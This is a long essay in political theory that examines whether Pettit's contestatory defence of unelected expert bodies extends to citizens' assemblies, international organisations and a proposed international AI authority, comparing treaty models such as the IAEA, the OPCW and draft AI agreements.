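Members of a mini-public often change their minds a lot. Supporters see this as the purpose of a mini-public, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, sees it as a reason not to give mini-publics binding power. The members' new opinions no longer match those of everyone else, who has not heard the evidence. If the members' decision becomes law, everyone else has to defer to it blindly.

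Lafont thinks people defer "blindly" when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made, by their own values, if they had known the facts, and she objects to this. An airline passenger who knows nothing about how radiation corrupts flight data still has good reason to think that safety regulators want what passengers want, so Lafont does not object to that kind of deference. In her view, experts may therefore set interest rates as long as the public has first settled the goals through an open political process.

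Pettit's sampling argument is only a partial answer, because a random sample indicates what an informed public would decide as a whole, not what any one person would decide. If 60 per cent of a panel supports a policy, about 40 per cent of an informed public would oppose it, and a person who wasn't on the panel may not know which side she would have taken. The argument is stronger when the majority is larger. After a vote of 92 per cent in favour, she would need some reason to think her values were unusual before concluding that she would have voted against the policy.

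In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont also uses lotteries to argue against Pettit's theory. She imagines a country that hands most decisions to many randomly selected groups, whose members change over time. No citizen has more power than another, so she thinks the country could satisfy non-domination, yet its people would not control their laws. Pettit can reply that an equal chance of joining the ruling group does not give citizens control over it. Citizens who could not challenge its decisions would be no better off than the subjects of his committee that always reasons well. His theory can therefore use mini-publics only alongside contestation.

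The political scientist Hubertus Buchstein would give mini-publics binding power only where politicians have a conflict of interest, as with electoral boundaries. Lafont objects that if these decisions need not match what the public wants, a few experts could make them faster and more cheaply. If they should match it, she argues, a mini-public is no more likely than a commission to achieve this, because its members' views will have moved away from everyone else's. But a lottery also prevents any party from packing the group with its friends, and Lafont accepts that random selection rules out the sort of group interest that biases politicians.

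Her alternative is for the whole public to inform itself and debate. That is reasonable to ask on abortion or the aims of a central bank, but no country will hold a national debate on each chemical exposure limit. On most regulatory questions, people who do not take part already defer to officials. A mini-public that can question those officials gives these people slightly more protection, provided that it doesn't make the final decision.

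Lafont accepts mini-publics that help the wider public to think. Her other worry, about accountability, also applies mainly to mini-publics with binding power. Members represent only themselves, and nobody can vote them out. The evidence that they behave responsibly comes mostly from groups that only gave advice, and she expects them to behave less responsibly once real power is at stake. Companies would have more reason to lobby 300 people whose vote could ban a product than to lobby an advisory group.

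### Dependence on organisers and experts

Somebody has to choose a mini-public's question, write its briefing and invite its experts. When the mini-public is supposed to check an expert body, the people who know the subject best may work for that body. In the French convention, members sometimes felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with what the members wanted. Edmonton's budget panel relied on help from city officials while it studied the officials' own budget.

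Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, argues that lay people can judge experts' claims without becoming experts themselves. They need to learn enough of the language to ask why the experts looked at some evidence and not other evidence, and which kind of mistake the experts were more anxious to avoid. Both questions involve values. Moore also recalls that when experts from Britain's agriculture ministry assessed the effect of Chernobyl fallout on sheep, they ignored what Cumbrian farmers knew. A random sample of 300 Britons would probably not have included a Cumbrian sheep farmer, so a panel needs to hear from the people a decision affects as well as from scientists.

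Selecting participants also involves political choices. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Efficiency to Deliberation* that an algorithm left people from the Pacific island states out of the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, on grounds of fairness. Because those states have so few people, this result is to be expected if fairness means giving everyone on earth the same chance of selection, but it is absurd if fairness means hearing from those whom climate change threatens most.

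Companies and governments that pay for a mini-public also decide what happens to its conclusions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) says public consultation helps companies understand what people expect, but does not commit Meta to changing anything. The French president promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", and the government then weakened several of the main ones. The European Commission, itself unelected, runs citizens' panels that report to it, including one on democratic resilience that finished in November 2026.

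An expert body should therefore not organise its own review. A separate office could run the panel, let the body's critics choose half the witnesses, and allow panel members to call others. It could publish the briefing so outsiders could check it for bias. For an important question, it might run two panels with different briefings. If both reached the same answer, the briefings would be less likely to explain it.

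### Mandate, review and reconsideration

A mini-public could help to set an expert body's mandate, review its decisions, or make it reconsider them.

Ordinary citizens are fairly well suited to setting a mandate, which is mostly a matter of values. A panel could consider how much unemployment a central bank should risk to bring down inflation, or how great a danger would justify withdrawing an AI model that hospitals use. It would not need secret evidence and would usually have time to think. But Edmonton shows that the panel must choose between specific options, and Lafont gives a good reason to leave the final decision to parliament or a referendum. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) goes further and proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. If its decisions were binding, billions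 of people would have to obey a group in which many countries had no members.

Mini-publics are poorly suited to reviewing individual decisions, which a tribunal with its own engineers would do better. A developer that has lost its licence is entitled to a ruling on its own evidence, with reasons, and to the same treatment as other developers. Three hundred people voting privately don't produce shared reasons, and the next 300 might decide a similar case differently. Juries do decide individual cases, but a judge tells them the law and their main task is to establish what happened. Secrecy is another obstacle, because it would be unsafe to show 300 members of the public how a model helps to make a pathogen.

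The most promising use of a citizens' panel is to make an expert body reconsider its decisions. A law could attach a consequence to the result of a poll, which would address Yang's objection that a poll cannot compel anyone. For example, if 60 per cent of a 300-person panel objected to a decision, the law could require the regulator to reopen it and answer the panel's concerns in public within three months. The regulator could keep its decision if it had good reasons, so nobody would have to defer to the panel. The panel could also object to a regulator's failure to act, which is hard to contest in other ways.

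The size of the panel and the threshold affect how often a panel would reach the threshold by chance. If an informed public were evenly divided, a random panel of 300 would reach 60 per cent less than one time in a thousand and 55 per cent about one time in twenty. A panel of 50 would reach 60 per cent about one time in ten, and a company that wanted delay might think those odds worth paying for. If the regulator decides which decisions go to a panel, it will avoid the embarrassing ones, so it would be better for a petition or a parliamentary committee to start the process.

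### A citizens' track in the UN talks

A group of campaigners and researchers wants to connect public deliberation to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of international meetings. In *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, Tim Davies and Anna Colom (2025) pointed to experiments with citizen input at climate summits and warned that industry might co-opt such deliberations if it paid for them.

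*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), a submission to the Dialogue's organisers, proposed a permanent "citizens' track". The Dialogue would identify questions for the public and invite local assemblies around the world to discuss them. The assemblies would report to the 2027 meeting, and a transnational assembly might follow. The submission cited a recent global assembly on climate, in which 100 people chosen by lottery spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. According to Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper that followed in July 2026 asked those who run international AI talks for "docking points", set places in the process where they would consider the results.

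The campaigners launched the paper at an official side event of the first Dialogue, in Geneva, but the governments did not adopt the idea there. The co-chairs' summary, as the UN describes it, lists four areas of convergence, none of which mentions citizens' assemblies. One calls for "multistakeholder engagement", but that phrase usually refers to companies and campaign groups. Connected by Data (2026) reported that at the end of July the project had no dedicated budget for its next steps, though its organisers still hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* says that Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

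Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* explains that the organisers have in mind anything from short local conversations to formal citizens' assemblies. Hundreds of local conversations would involve far more people than one global assembly, which Lafont should welcome, and participants could raise problems that diplomats had missed. But unless the organisers choose participants at random, the combined results will not indicate what the public thinks.

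The campaign's most useful request may be a modest one, that the UN track how public contributions affect the talks. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva, two days after the Dialogue began, complained that it is hard to tell how outside contributions shape the outcome of international AI talks. The UN could publish which proposals the co-chairs received, which they used and why they rejected the others. This would cost little, and the UN could do it before anyone pays for an assembly.

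## Contestation beyond the state

Even if the UN published its reasons for rejecting proposals, people who disliked those reasons could not vote anyone out, because there is no world electorate. A central bank works under a parliament that voters can replace, whereas international bodies answer to governments, some of which nobody elected. Pettit has always paired contestation with elections, so his defence of expert bodies would have to change to cover international ones.

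Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, grants that anyone who thinks democracy consists only in elections has good reason to see these international bodies as a new oligarchy. Their officials are at best appointees of governments, and many have to answer to the body itself, which could not work if they each took orders from home. He doesn't think a government's right to leave solves the problem, because the consequences of leaving are usually too severe. On the purely electoral view, joining can then look like a slave contract, like that of a foreigner who accepted a master in return for a life in Rome.

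The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Both are large and rich, so a threat to leave carries more weight from them than from a small country. The right to leave therefore gives the most control to states that already have the most influence.

### What replaces elections

Pettit's case for international bodies starts from what elections achieve within a country and looks for other ways to achieve it:

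| What elections do | Pettit's substitute |
|---|---|
| Make politicians search for policies that public reasons support | Governments look for ventures that benefit them all |
| Hold those in power to agreed policies | Governments and others contest what officials do |
| Stop a clique from taking over | Officials serve limited terms |

The first substitute is doubtful, because governments may overlook the interests of people they don't listen to. A fishing agreement could bring every member government more money from licences but leave village crews with less to catch. In a national election, an opposition party might take up the crews' cause. Limited terms also do less than Pettit expects. The World Bank's presidents serve fixed terms, yet every one has been American, and every managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has been European, because the governments with the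 most votes have informally agreed to this.

Control therefore depends mostly on contestation, which Pettit thinks may sometimes work better internationally than within a country. The governments that set up a body write its brief, so everyone knows which considerations should guide it. They can also insist on seeing how it decides and arrange impartial hearings for complaints. There are far fewer governments than citizens of a country, and each government has more means of persuasion than a citizen does. Pettit's condition is that no country or group of countries dominates the body, and many important bodies don't meet it. Any of five countries can veto most decisions of the UN Security Council, and the United States alone has enough votes to block the IMF's biggest decisions.

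Governments would do much of the contesting, because citizens of a democracy can punish a government that fails to stand up for them. International campaign groups would do some of it too. Pettit thinks their record is fairly good and notes that they need public support and money to survive, though he admits that nothing guarantees they will speak for interests that ordinary people widely share. Individuals could appeal directly where a channel exists. Elected assemblies might also help, as the European Parliament does when it rejects proposals from the unelected European Commission.

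Pettit also argues that international bodies help people contest their own governments. Until the 1990s, the Australian state of Tasmania kept laws against homosexual acts, apparently with majority support. In 1994 the UN's Human Rights Committee found that the laws violated a treaty Australia had joined, and the federal parliament used its power over treaties to override them. Pettit reasonably counts this as a gain for democracy in Tasmania. But the case is not evidence that anyone could have contested the committee itself. The laws' opponents used the committee against a government, and they needed an elected parliament to act on its finding.

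### Letting citizens' groups take part

Campaign groups could also help to make international decisions instead of only objecting to them. Pettit's *International Representation by State-independent Bodies* considers how far unions, cities or professional associations can represent a people in making such decisions. If only government delegates take part, and they follow strict instructions, an international body becomes a meeting of ambassadors who bargain from fixed positions. But if independent groups can commit a people without its state's agreement, the state may face conflicting promises. One group might agree to relax border controls while another agrees to police cooperation that depends on those controls.

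His solution is standby control by the state. Independent representatives propose and debate arrangements, and publish their proposals before governments approve them. A government that dislikes a proposal must state its objections and seek a response before it can veto the proposal, stay out of it or direct its representatives' votes, depending on the organisation's rules.

The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, already works somewhat like this. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and all four vote as they choose. The delegates can adopt a labour convention that some governments oppose, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. Even a government that voted against a convention has to put it before the authority that could enact it, normally the national legislature.

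This gives citizens' groups influence over what governments must consider. It suits agreements that still work when some countries decline them, such as rules on working hours. But a limit on ocean fishing may fail if the country with the largest fleet stays out. In that case, either that country has a veto or somebody must be able to bind it without its consent.

### Fewer shared reasons and no parliament

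Within a country, public reasons build up over decades of argument among people who share newspapers, parties and courts, whereas most international argument is among diplomats and specialists. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) wants international organisations to draw out "global public reasons" and to keep to policies and procedures consistent with them. He also thinks they should base any intervention in a country only on standards that states already recognise, not on ideals that some of them dispute.

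A larger public also makes decisions harder to contest. If public reasons are the norms that everyone accepts, as in Ingham's model, adding people can shrink the set of public reasons but never enlarge it. Suppose the citizens of one country all accept norms about food safety, small farmers and wildlife. Only two of ten possible pesticide rules satisfy all three norms. Their neighbours accept only the food safety norm, which seven of the ten rules satisfy. A regulator for the first country can choose between two rules, while a joint regulator for both countries can choose among seven. As a body's territory grows, public reasons rule out fewer of its possible decisions, so people have fewer grounds to contest them.

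Pettit can reply that governments may write further standards into the brief. A treaty that mentioned wildlife would bind the joint regulator even though the neighbours care only about safety. A precise treaty may also constrain officials more than a vague national consensus does. But governments negotiate treaties, so a brief reflects citizens' views only as well as their governments do.

International bodies also lack the parliament that keeps ultimate control in Pettit's scheme, since no elected assembly can rewrite their mandates or abolish them. Even the European Parliament cannot rewrite the EU's treaties, because changing them normally requires every member state to agree. Amending the UN Charter requires the agreement of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each national parliament has at most a small share of control, often only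 the power to block a change. A mandate that most members have come to regret can therefore stay in force because a few of them benefit from it.

### When a state does not represent its people

A citizen can control an international body through her government only if she can influence the government and the government can influence the body. In his 2016 article, Pettit treats these conditions as two aspects of one ideal: a free people is not dominated by its own state, and that state is not dominated from outside by other states, companies or international agencies. He concedes that the world falls far short of this ideal.

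The first condition fails in an authoritarian member state. Suppose its ruler accepts a fishing quota that suits a state-owned fleet and ruins the village crews. If only governments may appeal, nobody will appeal for the crews. Pettit's claim that governments have an incentive to champion their citizens was explicitly about governments that face democratic pressure at home, so it does not apply to this ruler.

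Pettit nevertheless thinks that a state can represent its people without being a democracy, as long as they acquiesce in its rule because they see some merit in its laws, and not from fear alone. This is a plausible account of who may sign treaties for a country, since other countries could hardly refuse to deal with every undemocratic government. But it leaves the people bound by decisions they do not control. Pettit's plan for independent groups does not help them much, because their ruler could step in to control anyone who claimed to speak for the country. Similarly, an authoritarian government can send a docile union official to the International Labour Organization as its workers' delegate, although the organisation has a committee that hears objections to such choices.

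The crews might do better to complain only about the harm to themselves, without claiming to represent others. They would need a way to do this without going through their government. The European Court of Human Rights provides one, but the Council of Europe expelled Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russians lost the right to complain to the court about anything their government did from that September onwards. Such channels depend on the membership of the state that people most need to complain about.

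A small democracy can fail the second condition while meeting the first. For example, a country with free elections might sell half its exports to a large neighbour. An international food agency proposes to approve a pesticide made by the neighbour's companies. The small country's voters and scientists oppose it, but its minister says nothing at the meeting because the neighbour has hinted that it might delay fruit shipments at the border. Under Pettit's test, the representatives of different peoples should be able to talk straight to one another, without any of them having to plead or being able to command. The minister fails this test even though her country has the same vote as every other.

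Outsiders may not notice the pressure, because silence from fear looks like agreement, but it occasionally leaves evidence. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent on average while that country holds a temporary seat on the Security Council. This pattern looks more like an attempt to buy votes than charity, although it doesn't show how any particular government voted.

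Pettit suggests that weaker states band together, and that help come from several countries at once so that no state depends on a single benefactor's goodwill. Secret ballots might also protect a small state's minister from pressure by a stronger neighbour. But they would hide her vote from her own citizens too, so small democracies have to choose between shielding their ministers from foreign pressure and letting citizens hold them to account for their votes.

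### Three alternatives to relying on states

Other theorists try to manage without the assumption that every state represents its people. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when an international body has the right to rule, which differs from people merely believing that it does. They think state consent is too weak a standard, and that expecting these bodies to be as democratic as a good national government is unrealistic. Their own standard has roughly these parts:

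- Democratic states continue to consent to the body.
- It does not persist in serious injustice.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide.
- Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders enough information to check all this and to dispute its goals and methods.

This deals with authoritarian rulers by not counting their consent, but it works less well for small democracies, whose consent may not be free. Many poor countries accepted the agreement that created the World Trade Organization because staying outside would have been worse. A republican will also object that a body could meet most of the standard even if the people living under its rules had no power to make it keep behaving well.

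Global administrative law is more practical and concentrates on procedure. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) named it in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, and thought it was growing largely unnoticed. They define it as the principles, procedures and review mechanisms that govern how global bodies make decisions and rules, leaving aside most of what the rules contain. Its main devices are familiar from national law: notice of proposals, a chance to comment, reasons for decisions, and review. They apply it to treaty organisations and to less formal networks such as the Basel Committee, in which national bank regulators agree on standards for one another's banks.

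The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a good example. Since 1993, people who think a Bank-financed project has harmed them have been able to ask the panel, without their government's support, to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel reports to the Bank's board, which represents the member governments and decides what to do.

The main weakness is that procedures don't settle who should have the final say, or for what purpose. If a bank's policy on resettling villagers is stingy, the villagers will still be poor even if the panel establishes that officials followed it. *Inter-Public Legality or Post-Public Legitimacy?* describes the field as moving legitimacy away from the will of nation-states and rebuilding it around "publicness". But it is hard to say which public the Basel Committee serves. When it invites comments on a draft, banks have far more reason and ability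 to reply than borrowers do. Poorer states are at a similar disadvantage in trade disputes because they are short of lawyers.

Both approaches mostly help people to judge or challenge what a body is already doing. The philosopher James Bohman also wants people to be able to raise new questions. Bohman (2007) argues that democracy should mean rule by peoples, in the plural, across national boundaries, but he does not want a world state. In an earlier article, he found it hard to imagine how powerful global institutions modelled on the nation-state could come about, and looked instead to the many decentralised ways people already regulate firms and governments.

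In his scheme, one person belongs to several overlapping publics. A farmer might be a citizen of India, a member of an international farmers' movement and one of the people a dam would displace. Democracy requires, at a minimum, that people in each of these positions can start a deliberation and put an item on the agenda. The publics then respond to one another's arguments and press institutions to act on them. This would help with a problem in Pettit's theory, which is that people normally can't contest a decision until it has been made.

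Lafont objects that being able to raise an issue is not the same as being able to decide it. Bohman answers with the example of a despot who lets his subjects vote, but only on candidates and questions he has chosen. Their votes give them little power because they cannot change the agenda. Bohman is right that voting is not enough, but it does not follow that power over the agenda is. Farmers upstream may want to stop a dam that a city downstream wants for its water, and each group is a public with a good claim to be heard. Somebody has to decide between them, and it is not obvious from Bohman's account of many publics who that should be.

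### Complaint or control

A sceptic can accept all these devices and still deny that they amount to the editorial control Pettit has in mind, because without elections people can only complain. A national regulator obeys a tribunal partly because the government would enforce the ruling, and voters might punish a government that didn't. An international body may have nobody above it to enforce a ruling.

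The sceptic could point to fishermen and farmers in Gujarat, in western India, who obtained a critical report on the International Finance Corporation and won against it in the US Supreme Court, but could not make it do anything. The corporation, the part of the World Bank group that lends to companies, had helped to finance a coal-fired power station that they said polluted their water and air and drove away the fish. The corporation's complaints office found serious faults in how it had supervised the project but could not order a remedy, and the complainants thought that management did too little. They sued in the United States. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the corporation's claim to almost complete immunity from lawsuits, but lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at its centre had taken place in India.

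Pettit's best reply is that people are subject to outside power even without an international body. In the 2016 article he describes a multinational company that threatens to move jobs elsewhere unless a country cuts its corporation tax or weakens its environmental rules. The country's parliament is formally in charge, but the company has removed or penalised some of its options. If many countries agreed on a minimum tax, the threat would lose much of its force and each parliament could choose more freely. A strong state can also use sanctions to narrow a weak one's choices, and common rules may be the weak state's only protection. Giving up some formal authority can therefore leave citizens with more control over how they live.

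This reply gives a convincing reason to create international bodies, but it does not show that people control those bodies once they exist. Similarly, the harm a plant manager could do is a reason to have a safety regulator, but it does not show that workers control the regulator. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, accepts a weaker conclusion, that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. That may be a sufficient reason to comply with them, but a republican has to ask for more, because a master can do good without being controlled by the people under him.

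The sceptic's claim is too sweeping, because some complaints have changed the outcome. In 1998 a group of mostly rich countries abandoned a treaty on foreign investment after campaigners had publicised the draft and France had pulled out of the talks. Tasmania's laws fell because a federal parliament acted on a UN finding. In the *Kadi* cases, European judges refused to uphold an asset freeze that the Security Council had required. In each case the objectors reached an institution with power of its own, which then refused to support what they opposed. International bodies rarely have police or prisons, so they rely on governments and courts to carry out their decisions, and people can exert control through those institutions.

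Such control is real but very unequal. It is greatest for people with independent courts and governments that have to listen to them, who already had the most control at home. Others can sometimes use those courts, as Kadi could because he had assets in Europe, but a man on the same list whose money was all in Saudi Arabia could not.

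## Whether the defence fits an international AI authority

An order from an AI authority could take effect in every member state on the same day, and most of the people it affected could not turn to courts like the ones that heard Kadi's case. How well they could contest the order would depend on the powers states gave the authority and whose complaints it had to hear.

### What exists in December 2026

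The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on August 26, 2025. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations, the members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Before nominations opened, TIME's *The U.N.’s AI Turning Point* had warned that a panel dominated by a few governments and powerful firms would lose legitimacy before it began. Because the Secretary-General draws up the list, it matters who holds that post. António Guterres is stepping down, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical.

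The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on July 1, 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate AI but may act too late if they wait for solid evidence.

The panel informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations describes as a platform where all governments and stakeholders can discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and has no power over anyone. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers the meeting, and the divide in its title is a serious obstacle to any treaty that needs both countries.

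Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that he wants a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 has no court or inspectors, so each government would have to carry out the compact itself, and people could contest their government's actions only as far as national law allowed.

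### Proposals for a body with power

World leaders called for coordination on AI at the UN in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. Others have proposed solutions of this kind.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Robinson also belongs to the Elders, a group of former leaders that has wanted an international AI safety body since May 2023 (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). The precedents Robinson and Üzümcü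 cite are a good reason to think that states could create such a body. Whether anyone could contest its decisions would depend on which parts of those precedents states copied.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, track the specialised chips needed for training, and restrict some research, but people could keep using existing models. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

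An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that did the daily work. Any member state could complain about how another was carrying out the treaty. The other state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't resolve the complaint, it would go to the Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed.

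If an American inspector refused to let a French company train a model, the company could not complain. France could, but the United States would help decide the complaint and could block any finding against itself. This breaks Pettit's rule against judging one's own case. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as more flexible and as reflecting which countries lead in AI, and they allow negotiators to add other countries.

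The other members would have little control over the terms, because the council could amend the treaty for everyone. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or change the limits on research, and people who reported violations would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum. But nobody could appeal a decision against them to an independent judge.

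Other proposals have different gaps. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the states involved choose, so a state that expected to lose could refuse to go to any court. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, proposes starting with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, which would build legitimacy over time. That would be faster than waiting for every country, but the coalition's decisions could affect people whose governments had never joined, and its member companies would be helping to regulate themselves.

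*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how such treaties might end. Its closest precedent is START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which was set to expire after fifteen years unless both sides agreed to extend it. An expiry date would make governments reconsider an authority's mandate, which matters because there is no world parliament to review it. Scher and colleagues set no end date because they want the restrictions to last as long as the danger does.

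### The nuclear and chemical models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that a country has diverted no material, it can report the country to the Security Council. Under the standard agreement, the board must first give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The agreement also provides for independent arbitration of disputes, but it excludes disputes about this finding, which is the one most likely to bring sanctions.

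The evidence may be secret too. In 2008 the agency asked Iran to answer allegations of weapons research, but reported that it could not give Iran some of the documents behind them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which Üzümcü led, has a better rule for one kind of decision. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council (31 members) vote within twelve hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote.

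Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from the OPCW but reversed the default. Under their draft, every member of the Executive Council would have to approve an inspection, so either the United States or China could block one, even at its own data centres. The two could still watch each other through their own intelligence services, but smaller states would have to rely on what those services chose to share.

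| Body or draft | Who may object | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | States | A board of 35 governments, or arbitrators on some questions | No arbitration over the most serious finding |
| OPCW | States | A council of 41 governments | 31 votes needed to stop a challenge inspection |
| Scher and colleagues | States | At first, the United States and China | Either can block a finding or an inspection |
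| 2023 compute cap | States | Whoever the states involved agree on | No ruling if one of them refuses |

The OPCW's rule protects an accused state from harassment without letting it block scrutiny of itself. But no state asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is no record of how the council handles one involving a powerful member.

Neither organisation hears appeals against its findings from companies or individuals, who must rely mainly on national law for protection. An American chemical company, for instance, can refuse to admit OPCW inspectors until a judge issues a warrant. A company in a country without independent courts has no comparable protection.

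The OPCW's employees can take complaints against it to an international tribunal. In 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended. He complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. States have therefore accepted that independent judges may rule against an international body, at least when the complaint comes from its staff. But Bustani never returned to the job, and the head of an AI authority who angered a powerful member might also be forced out.

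### How much contestation each power needs

An authority could have any of four main powers, and each would need different safeguards:

| Power | What could go wrong | What people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Governments follow bad advice | Published evidence and reasons, and room for experts to dissent |
| Inspecting | Secrets leak, or a rival uses inspections to harass | A quick way to stop abusive requests, and a right to answer the findings |
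| Licensing | A safe model stays off the market, or a dangerous one reaches it | Reasoned decisions, and an independent appeal for both the applicant and the people at risk |
| Ordering withdrawal | People lose a service they depend on | Everything that licensing needs, as well as rapid review, temporary access for essential users and an expiry date |

Advice becomes power when a law attaches consequences to it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. California requires businesses to warn people about many of the substances the agency identifies. After the agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, California added it to the list of substances that require a warning. The manufacturer could not appeal the classification to an international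 court, but it and several farm groups sued in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that requiring the warning violated their right to free speech. If a treaty required states to restrict any AI model that the UN panel called dangerous, the panel would need much stronger safeguards than it has now.

For licensing, the best precedent is the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company under contract with it, or a state-sponsored applicant it has rejected, can bring a case before a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges may not substitute their own discretion for the authority's, which is roughly how national courts treat expert regulators. But a fishing crew that feared mining would reduce its catch could not bring such a case itself.

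### The four objectors

In the imagined case, the authority has withdrawn a model because secret tests showed that it could help someone make a pathogen. If states had simply copied the IAEA and the OPCW, the four objectors would be in this position:

| Objector | Basis: can it learn the grounds? | Channel: can it object in time? | Forum: does someone independent decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only what its government passes on | Only if its government objects | No, governments decide |
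| Host state | Probably, in confidence | Yes | No, and it may be one of the judges |
| Second state | Perhaps a summary, which it cannot test | Yes, if it can afford the case | No, governments decide |
| Hospital | No | No | No |

Nobody meets all three conditions. Arms control treaties regulate states, which makes sense for warheads because governments own them. But private companies own most leading AI models, and many people who rely on those models live in other countries.

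Pettit's defence can be made to work for the developer. States could give the developer a direct right of appeal, as they did for seabed mining companies. It would have enough information to contest the allegation if it received a summary and its vetted engineers could examine the tests in a secure room. The tribunal would need its own laboratory to repeat the experiment and test any filter the developer proposed. Similar arrangements already exist, although no international body combines them.

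The host state needs less help. It helped write the treaty, has experts who can assess the evidence, and can speak for its company. Its voters have lost some control over an important industry, but the state could still argue before the tribunal. Its objections could succeed because of its power rather than their merit, so it should have no vote on the outcome.

The second state has a right to object but no engineers to judge whether the finding is sound. It needs a new technical counterpart to the trade law centre in Geneva, with specialists who could read the secret file on behalf of several poorer countries. The authority should also have to publish how it weighed the losses in countries without an AI industry. If it had written only that the danger outweighed the economic cost, the state could reply that the authority had not counted the scans its hospitals would leave unread.

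A hospital that uses an AI model to read scans has no reason to ask it about pathogens, so if an authority restricted the model, the hospital might safely keep a version that only read scans. To do so, it would need an independent official whom users could approach directly and who could order temporary access. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has such an official. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears people without their government's support, but it cannot order a remedy, so states would have to create a stronger office.

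The authority should publish which users got temporary access and how long each waited. If hospitals in powerful countries kept access to a restricted model while a hospital elsewhere waited a month for an answer, that hospital would have good reason to deny that its treatment was just bad luck.

Even then, the hospital could contest only how the order applied to it. The treaty would define how much danger justifies a withdrawal. To change that definition, the hospital's patients would have to persuade their own government, which would then have to persuade many others, whereas with a national regulator they could campaign for their parliament to change it. The defence therefore fails for the authority's mandate. An expiry date would reduce the problem by forcing governments to vote on the mandate again, but it would not give the patients a vote.

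### Urgent and irreversible decisions

Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but a simple calculation shows why the hearing still matters. Let *p* be the chance that the authority's finding is right, and let *H* be the number of people who would die during a hearing if the finding is right and the model stays available. Let *C* be the number who would die in the same period because hospitals had lost the model. To save the most lives, the authority should act before the hearing whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*.

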